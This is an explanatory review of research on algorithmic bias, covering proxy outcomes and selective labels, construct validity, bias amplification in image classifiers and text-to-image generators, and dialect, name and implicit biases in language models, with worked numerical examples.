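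Suppose two men were each arrested three times last year. The first lives where police catch half of all offenses, so he probably committed about 6. The second lives where they catch a quarter, so he probably committed about 12. If the average among people with records is 8 in both places, and each man's number of offenses moves halfway toward that average next year, the first will commit 7 and the second 10. But the first can expect 3.5 arrests and the second 2.5. A model that knows their neighborhoods will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, and a judge who reads the score as a measure of danger will detain him even though he will commit fewer offenses. Without the neighborhood, the model would rate the two men equally.

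In general, suppose *Y* is the real outcome, *Y′* is the stand-in, *Z* is the input in question and *X* is all the other inputs. If the model's prediction changes in a straight line with *Z*, then leaving out *Z* improves predictions of *Y* whenever

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

The rule applies when, among people alike in every other respect, the input goes up with the stand-in but down with the real outcome, or the reverse. It doesn't apply if the stand-in differs from the real outcome only by random error unrelated to the inputs. In that case, more information never hurts on average.

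Nobody can calculate the first covariance without data on the real outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate who reoffended, and whether the location of the arrest improved the predictions depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas. They could check with health data, so they trained two models to predict medical costs from a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out demographic details and past spending. At every program size they tried, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients.

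### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Sometimes the outcome is worth predicting, but the records contain it for only some people. Courts learn whether defendants would commit a crime before trial only if judges release them. Lenders see repayment only from people they lent to, and employers see job performance only from people they hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also finds it in medical testing, policing, content moderation and financial auditing. In child welfare, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for the reports an agency chose to investigate.

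Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two neighborhoods, and 80 of the applicants from each would repay. Its loan officers are stricter with applicants from the second neighborhood.

| | First neighborhood | Second neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Applicants approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 72 (90%) | 38 (95%) |
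| Good applicants refused | 8 | 42 |

Applicants from the two neighborhoods are equally creditworthy, but the second looks safer in the bank's records, which don't show that the bank turned away 42 good customers there. If the bank trains and tests a model only on its own borrowers, the test won't reveal this either.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that one response to missing outcomes is to treat the people whose outcomes are known as if they represented everyone. Lenders also use "reject inference", which fills in estimated outcomes for the people they refused. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail, even if the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. Reweighting, for example, lets released defendants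 represent similar people who stayed in jail, but this is impossible if judges detained everyone of that type. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This works if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the filled-in labels will reproduce it.

A better method is available when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) credits two studies of bail with using this to compare algorithms with judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them are rearrested, while a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants and 27 are rearrested. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 20 additional people, whom the strict judge would have kept in jail,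 account for an estimated 13 rearrests, a rate of 65%. The method still gives no information about the 10 people both judges would detain, and rearrest is still only a stand-in for crime.

### Checking a target against something better

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to algorithms. They call the idea to be measured a construct and ask whether its measurement is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. One scoring system gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that it was not measuring teaching ability. Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

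| Aspect of validity | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | People with high medical costs do tend to be sick |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | Arrest records omit unsolved crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures already known to be sound? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
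| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Medical spending also reflects access to care |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what is already known about the subject? | Low income goes with poor health, but not among students from wealthy families, so income is an incomplete measure of class |
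| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Test-based scores encourage teachers to teach to the test |

Held-out testing cannot answer these questions because it reuses the same kind of label. Jacobs and Wallach also warn against comparing one doubtful measure with another. Two risk scores based on arrests will probably agree, but this is no evidence that either one measures crime. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to the newer practice of using language models to judge the quality of other models' output.

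Every target is imperfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls measurement bias inevitable, and a doctor or judge working without an algorithm relies on stand-ins too. Not every imperfection is unfair, since random errors that affect all groups equally need not favor anyone. But some targets are much worse than others, and it is sometimes possible to find out which.

Such a test requires a second measure, for at least a sample of people, that is closer to what matters and doesn't share the first measure's errors. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare spending with laboratory results. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people sped, and found that ticketing differed between neighborhoods even after accounting for speeding. If a better measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues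 recommend collecting it for a smaller group and using that data to decide which inputs to keep. No comparable measure exists for crime as a whole, so researchers can only simulate the real outcome under different assumptions and see whether their conclusions change.

A care program needs to know who would benefit from it, and even a perfect measure of illness would be only a stand-in for that. Health systems assume that the sickest patients would benefit most, which may be wrong for some patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that institutions should judge a predictive system by its effect on people's lives, which they can measure with a trial. They cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. They also cite an observational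 study suggesting that a Wisconsin system for predicting which students will drop out of school had little or no effect on how students did.

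## Do trained models exaggerate the bias in their data or only copy it?

Even with sound labels and a sensible target, training can widen a gap between groups, because exaggeration is sometimes the most accurate strategy. Suppose a model has to say whether the cook in a blurry picture is a man or a woman, and 66% of such pictures show women. A model that always answers "woman" is right 66% of the time. A model that copies the proportions in the data, answering "woman" for a random 66% of the pictures and "man" for the rest, is right only 55% of the time:

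0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.55.

Training rewards correct answers, so it favors the first model, which never reports a man cooking.

Most pictures are clearer than that. Suppose the model always recognizes gender in clear pictures, a fraction *a* of the pictures are too blurry to tell, and women are 66% of the cooks in both kinds. The share of cooks it labels as women is then

0.66 × (1 − *a*) + 1 × *a* = 0.66 + 0.34*a*.

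If half the pictures are blurry, the model labels 83% of the cooks as women. It exaggerates because it must give a single answer even when it is uncertain. A model that could output a 66% probability that the cook is a woman would not exaggerate, nor would a model that was always right.

### Measuring the exaggeration

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, looked for this effect in two collections of labeled pictures. One recorded 212 activities and who was doing them, and the other recorded 66 kinds of object that appeared alongside people. For each activity or object *o* and gender *g*, they calculated a bias score from the number of pictures *c* in which the two occurred together:

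*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) ÷ [*c*(*o*, man) + *c*(*o*, woman)].

The score for cooking and women is the share of cooks who are women. The researchers calculated it once from the training labels (*b*\*) and again from a trained model's labels for new pictures (*b̃*). They then took the gender that was in the majority for each activity in the training data, and averaged the change in its share:

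mean amplification = (1 ÷ number of activities) × Σ [*b̃*(*o*, *g*) − *b*\*(*o*, *g*)], summed over every pair with *b*\*(*o*, *g*) > ½.

Men were 33% of the cooks in the training data but 16% of those in the model's predictions. The mean amplification was 0.050 for activities, or 5 percentage points, and 0.036 for objects. It was larger where the data were already lopsided, averaging 0.072 for activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the pictures. Cooking was an extreme case, though, and only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

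Zhao and colleagues also tested a correction that adjusts a model's answers without retraining it. A program labels all the test pictures and checks whether the share of men in each activity is within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. If "woman cooking" is too common, the program subtracts a small penalty from its score and labels the pictures again, for up to 100 rounds. On the test pictures, mean amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects. Performance dropped by less than 0.2 points, because the first labels to change are those that scored only slightly higher than an alternative. In the cooking example, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. The method needs a whole batch of pictures at once, so it would not suit a system that handles one case at a time.

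### Guessing the object from the person, or the person from the object

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalyzed the same model's predictions for objects and found that the original measure could mislead. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions. The increase came from errors in the gender labels. When a keyboard was present, the model labeled the person a man 78% of the time, when the correct figure was 70%. It did not predict too many keyboards in pictures of men, since it detected them in 0.20% of those pictures when 0.32% contained one. Few applications need gender predictions, and a developer could remove the error by leaving them out.

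The original measure also misclassified ovens as a male object, because men were 56% of the people pictured with them. But men were about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens appeared with women more often than chance would predict. The model's predictions lowered men's share for ovens by 10 points, which strengthened the stereotype, but the original measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

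Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed two separate measures. For each group *a* and object or activity *t*, they calculate one of these differences:

- from person to object: Δ = P(model reports *t* | person is *a*) − P(*t* is present | person is *a*)
- from object to person: Δ = P(model reports *a* | *t* is present) − P(person is *a* | *t* is present)

The measure reverses the sign of Δ if *a* and *t* occur together no more often than chance would predict (P(*a* and *t*) ≤ P(*a*) × P(*t*)), then averages over all the pairs. Suppose a set of pictures shows 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men painting, and a model reports 34 of the women and 6 of the men painting. Δ is +0.10 for women (34/40 − 30/40) and −0.10 for men. Men and painting occur together less often than chance would predict, so the sign for men is reversed and the average is 0.10.

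To test the measures, the researchers blocked out the people in the pictures. The original measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people's gender had made the model more biased. The new measures separated two opposite changes. Amplification from person to object fell slightly because the person was no longer visible. Amplification from object to person rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had to predict gender from the surroundings.

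Much of the original result for objects came from a badly placed cutoff. The model labeled 75.6% of the people as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff until the totals matched, and mean amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a bigger improvement than the 100-round correction achieved. The average can be near zero even when amplification rises for some objects and falls for others, so they recommend reporting each pair as well. They also found that equally accurate models can differ widely in amplification because of random choices in training. A single training run is therefore weak evidence, yet 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed reported results without error bars.

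### When models amplify

Real photographs have too many overlapping patterns to show what causes amplification, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial bias they could control. They randomly split the categories in standard image collections into "positive" and "negative" and trained models to tell the two apart. Inverted and normal pictures stood in for social groups. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion then helped predict the label, although it had nothing to do with what the picture showed.

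The models did not amplify bias when the data contained none. When inversion predicted the answer perfectly, the bias could not grow because it was already at its maximum. Between these extremes, the models consistently amplified the bias, usually more as the bias in the data increased. The researchers trained at least 20 models for each setting to average out random variation.

Amplification was lowest in medium-sized models and higher in both smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large models have the capacity to learn both clues and use inversion to become more confident. When they varied regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple, the penalty that minimized amplification was almost three times as strong as the one that maximized accuracy.

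Amplification was also strongest early in training, when the models could detect inversion but could not yet recognize what the pictures showed. To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the subject of the picture defined the group. With the roles swapped, the models reduced the bias early in training. The researchers also blended two pictures, one indicating the group and the other the correct answer, and varied how visible each was. The models reduced the bias when the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group was much easier to see than the answer.

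This condition probably holds in many real tasks. A photograph usually gives strong clues to a person's apparent gender but weak ones to whether the person is a lawyer. But the condition is awkward to check, because measuring how easily a model can recognize race or gender requires building a model that does so. The experiments also covered only pictures, with two groups and two possible answers. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical account of how model size, regularization, group imbalance and label errors interact, but describes the mechanism behind earlier findings as not fully clear.

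Automated exam scoring provides a test with real people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained a language model to score eighth graders' short answers on five questions from California's state science test. Human raters gave the top score to a smaller share of English learners than of other students. The model widened this gap on all five questions, by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3–9% of the original gap. The researchers break the increase down into two kinds of error:

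increase in gap = (*U*<sub>others</sub> − *U*<sub>learners</sub>) + (*D*<sub>learners</sub> − *D*<sub>others</sub>),

where *U* is the share of a group whose answers the model wrongly raises to the top score and *D* is the share it wrongly lowers from it. If the model upgrades 4% of other students and 2% of English learners, and downgrades 3% of each, the gap grows by 2 points.

The human and the model scored the same kind of answers from the same students, so their scores can be compared directly. But Wang and colleagues used only 1% of the available training answers, about 1,400 per question, to imitate tests with little data, so the result may not apply to a model trained on all of them. Top-scoring answers by English learners were rare. Adding 20 more real ones reduced the amplification on four of the five questions, though the change was tiny on one of those four. Adding 20 artificial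 ones, which a chatbot made by rewriting other students' best answers in the style of English learners, also reduced it on four.

### Image generators and the wording of captions

Image generators seem to amplify bias dramatically. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with the captioned web pictures on which it was trained. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used software to judge the person's gender. They measured how much further the output was from an even split than the training pictures were:

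amplification = |% women in output − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|.

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the output, so the model amplified the bias by 15 percentage points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But the captions were worded differently from the prompts. About 60% mentioned the person's gender, and people tend to mention it when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Pictures captioned "female mechanic" raise the share of women in the training data, but the model learns little from them about what "mechanic" means on its own. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the model's output.

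The captions also differed from the prompts in other ways. Some captions with the word "president" described presidents of companies and sports teams, while the model drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison using only training pictures whose captions were closer to the prompts.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
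| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |

The remaining amplification depended heavily on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that did not mention gender. These figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero, and the amplification could build up if later models learn from the generated pictures.

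Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing short prompts with detailed captions. Girrbach and colleagues likewise found that simple counts in the training data explain most of the gender bias in such models. The cause makes little difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it affects the remedy. If the cause is the way people write captions, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the drop in women from 25% to 10% of engineers as its example of amplification, though Seshadri and colleagues used those numbers to show how the comparison misleads.

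### One model, different amounts of bias

The settings used to generate a picture also affect the bias. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, it calculates one correction that takes account of the prompt and another that ignores it. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

correction used = prompted + *w* × (prompted − unprompted).

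The number *w* is the guidance scale. Raising it makes pictures match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

A simplified calculation shows how guidance can amplify bias. Suppose 70% of the pictures a model associates with "lawyer" show men, and 50% of its pictures overall do. With *w* = 1, guidance roughly squares each gender's share among lawyers and divides it by that gender's share overall. Men get a weight of 0.7² ÷ 0.5 = 0.98 and women get 0.3² ÷ 0.5 = 0.18, so about 84% of the lawyers in the output are men. Real generators do not follow this formula exactly, but it gives the direction of the effect.

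In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied settings such as guidance and the number of steps while leaving the trained models unchanged. Some of the models had learned from data with a known bias, such as handwritten digits in which 90% of the examples of each digit had the same background color. The output could be less biased than the training data with low guidance or few steps, and more biased with high guidance or many steps. The researchers suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors early, which push some pictures toward rarer results.

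Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps, which means that between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 77 of the lawyers were women. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, which suggests that using fewer steps could reduce the bias with little loss of quality. The study did not measure the share of men among lawyers in the training pictures, so this result doesn't show whether the model amplified the bias. But because the bias varies with the number of steps, a claim about how biased an image generator is should include the settings used.

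Guidance has the same effect in newer generators. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) isolates the bias that guidance adds in two of them, SD3 and FLUX.2. On SD3, guidance increased the share of men in 75.0% of cases for jobs held mostly by men, and the share of women in 70.8% of cases for jobs held mostly by women. The increases were also larger for the male-majority jobs.

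The study attributes the difference to the unprompted pictures, which leaned female. In the simplified calculation, if 60% of unprompted pictures show women, a job that is 70% male becomes 89% male, while a job that is 70% female becomes only 78% female. When the researchers shifted the unprompted pictures toward men, the difference between the two kinds of job shrank from 3.8 to 0.3 points on SD3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2.

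### Larger than what?

Wang and Russakovsky tested how much the choice of baseline matters by having a language model fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about people's occupations. The model's amplification was 0.137 when measured against an even split between "he" and "she", and 0.037 when measured against how often the pronouns and occupations occur together in Wikipedia, part of its training data. Against US employment figures, it was −0.125, so the same answers seemed to reduce bias.

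*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses employment figures as its baseline. By its measure, the image generator Gen-4 exaggerates the gender imbalance in US occupations by about 44%, and GPT Image 1 by about 26%. A model could produce this result just by copying training images that were already more imbalanced than the workforce, though what users see may matter more to them than the cause.

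A weaker comparison supports the claim that a medical language model mostly creates its own bias. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, inserted phrases such as "Black male" into sentences from hospital notes and checked how the model's predictions of words like "refused" changed. Soetan then compared each change with how often the word appeared in the notes of patients of that race. In 21 of 32 statistically significant results, the change in prediction and the difference in word frequency went in opposite directions, which the paper calls amplification.

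However, a model that reverses a difference in its data has not exaggerated it. Coin flips would produce at least 21 mismatches out of 32 about once in 18 tries. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the model learns from nearby words, and a word can be common in Black patients' notes without appearing near the word "Black". Soetan acknowledges that the inserted phrases may be rare in the training notes and that the word counts ignore context. The results suggest that the model fails to reproduce simple word frequencies, but not that it enlarges a bias in them.

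Similarly, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that speech translation models did not consistently give each term the gender it most often had in their training data, so a model can depart from its data without exaggerating the bias in it.

The evidence for amplification is strongest when researchers compare labels with predictions for the same kind of case, as with the exam answers and the inverted pictures, or change one setting in a fixed model. It is weakest when the prompts differ from the training text or the baseline comes from another source. Even careful comparisons leave some of the difference between data and output unexplained. Matching captions to prompts did not remove all of Stable Diffusion's amplification. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) found that even in generators that use neither prompts nor guidance, traits appeared in the output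 at different rates than in the training pictures. The shifts were larger in BigGAN, an older type of generator, than in diffusion models with similar image quality scores.

Nobody can yet reliably set the amount of bias in a model in advance, which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe as an open problem in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US employment figures. Matching those proportions in the training pictures is not enough, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no existing training method produces the intended result.

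## How biased are today's language models?

Chatbots run on language models, which are trained in several stages, and each stage can change how biased a model is. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text and picks up associations like the ones Caliskan and colleagues found in word embeddings. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Preference training then steers the model toward answers people prefer.

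Fine-tuning can add bias. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found that models fine-tuned on tweets by US partisans took on the biases in those tweets. Preference training can teach a model to avoid stereotypes, but it can also pass on the prejudices of the people who choose the preferred answers. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning. They point out that no study has measured how bias changes through the whole training process.

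Developers can also hide a bias without retraining the model. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's associations stayed the same. Training can also hide a language model's bias if it changes little more than the answers to direct questions about race or gender, so researchers use indirect tests as well.

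### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The paired texts had the same meaning and neither mentioned race, so any difference had to come from the dialect. Because people who write differently may also write about different things, the researchers repeated the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect and found similar results.

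The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. An earlier draft, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with the dialect. GPT-4's were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

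The models also judged speakers of African American English more harshly. They associated these speakers less with jobs in general, and least with jobs that usually require a degree, such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. Because real courts don't sentence people on the basis of a tweet, these figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in practice. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors in it, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing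 could not explain the results.

They think the direct and indirect results differed because people recognize open racism but often miss prejudice against a dialect. Developers filter out racist text and reward polite answers about racial groups, but the usual preference data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. As evidence, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5's adjectives for African Americans were much more favorable, but its adjectives for speakers of the dialect averaged −1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2, not significantly different from GPT-3's −1.15.

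But GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment, applying preference training to two small Llama models and testing them every 100 steps. The models' agreement with openly stated stereotypes fell almost to zero, while their tendency to make stereotyped word choices stayed roughly the same.

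Newer models still show dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini by having them rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank candidates.

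Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in also widened the gap, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two teams asked the models different questions. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, which probably triggers the answers that developers have trained models to give. Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect and asked for a rating of the tweet. They also fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap on some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but it helped less consistently when they compared two.

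### Models that pass the standard tests

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) found a similar divergence without using dialect. The researchers first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

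The researchers then gave eight models lists of words and told them to write one of two names or labels next to each word. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" next to 14 school subjects. It used each label seven times. Five of the seven "girl" subjects were in the humanities and arts, and five of the seven "boy" subjects were in science or math. The bias score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

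5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

A balanced answer scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. GPT-4 scored 1 when matching "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, because it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

Across the models, bias was significant on 19 of 21 topics, all but Asian and Hispanic names. On sexual orientation, the bias favored gay people. The test has two weaknesses. The instructions don't offer the option of leaving a word unmatched, and "black" and "white" are also colors with associations of their own. When the researchers used African names instead, the bias was smaller but did not disappear.

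Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then assigned one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. These biases shrank when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time.

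When GPT-4's word score was one point higher, the odds that it made a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so the word task may have influenced the decision that followed.

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test with and without this step on 15 topics where Bai and colleagues had found bias.

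| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative, because the OpenAI comparison uses two different models. Reasoning reduced bias most on well-known stereotypes, such as the link between Black people and guilt. It made no significant difference for words about skin tone or weight, and it did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of the word "cause". This may be because models reason their way to a fairer answer only when they recognize a stereotype. If so, the improvement may not extend to tasks where the stereotype is harder to spot.

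### Identical résumés with different names

Researchers have also adapted the economists' résumé experiment, with language models in place of employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model acted as a hiring manager, considering one candidate at a time and answering "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screening, with reasoning turned off. For the race comparison, each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white.

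GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, which gives a gap of

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

That is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a field experiment with large US employers. None of the later models significantly favored white candidates or men. The table gives the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favored white candidates or men.

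| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Neither the racial gap nor the gender gap for GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, was distinguishable from zero. The largest gap in favor of Black candidates was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest in favor of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

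Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and have since moved toward neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not examine how developers trained the models. Other recent models, including GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, still favored Black candidates by 1 to 2 points. The evidence for a reversal since 2023 also depends on a single old model.

Language models estimated lower salaries for women than for men in one experiment. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them fairly old, estimated a salary for every version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates averaged 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter,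 estimated $899 more for men on average. Differences by race were less consistent.

The versions differed in wording as well as names, however. Women's résumés might say "understanding" and "people manager", while men's might say "technical" and "technical lead", which an employer could read as descriptions of different jobs. The researchers therefore gave men and women the same wording on 300 résumés and tested four models. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when acting as a recruiter, but in only one when acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

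### Why do the results disagree?

Other résumé experiments have also had conflicting results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by An and colleagues in which models favored white over Hispanic applicants, and a 2025 study, also led by An, in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. They also cite a 2024 study that found a bias against men. Gao and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues found no bias by race or gender, but its résumés also differed in experience and skills, which could have hidden an effect.

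Studies disagree partly because they signal a person's group in different ways. Gao et al. and Kondapally et al. both tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Both models favored candidates with distinctively Black names, and both rated tweets in African American English worse. A developer could therefore conclude that these models favor Black people or disfavor them, depending on whether the developer tested only names or only dialect. The economists' famous experiment gave developers years of warning about names, but prejudice against a dialect is less obvious.

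Results also depend on what the model has to produce. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, the same résumés led to clearly lower salary estimates for women but only a slight tilt toward management jobs for men. The written recommendations used warmer words for women and fewer words about leadership and ability, though much of this difference came from wording the researchers had put in the résumés. They also cite a study of three tasks that found the strongest bias in salary negotiation advice and negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions.

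Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. In the 2024 study by An and colleagues, acceptance rates varied across the 820 prompt templates. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about a job. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. A model that appears neutral in a short prompt may therefore be biased in a longer one, and the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

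### Do models amplify human bias and get worse?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that bias in language models is largely hidden, that models exaggerate the biases of the people whose writing they learn from, and that newer generations are worse. They also argue that people adopt a model's biases when they work with it, and they call for a public register of model biases. Banaji is a psychologist known for work on implicit bias in people. The paper is a commentary and presents no new data.

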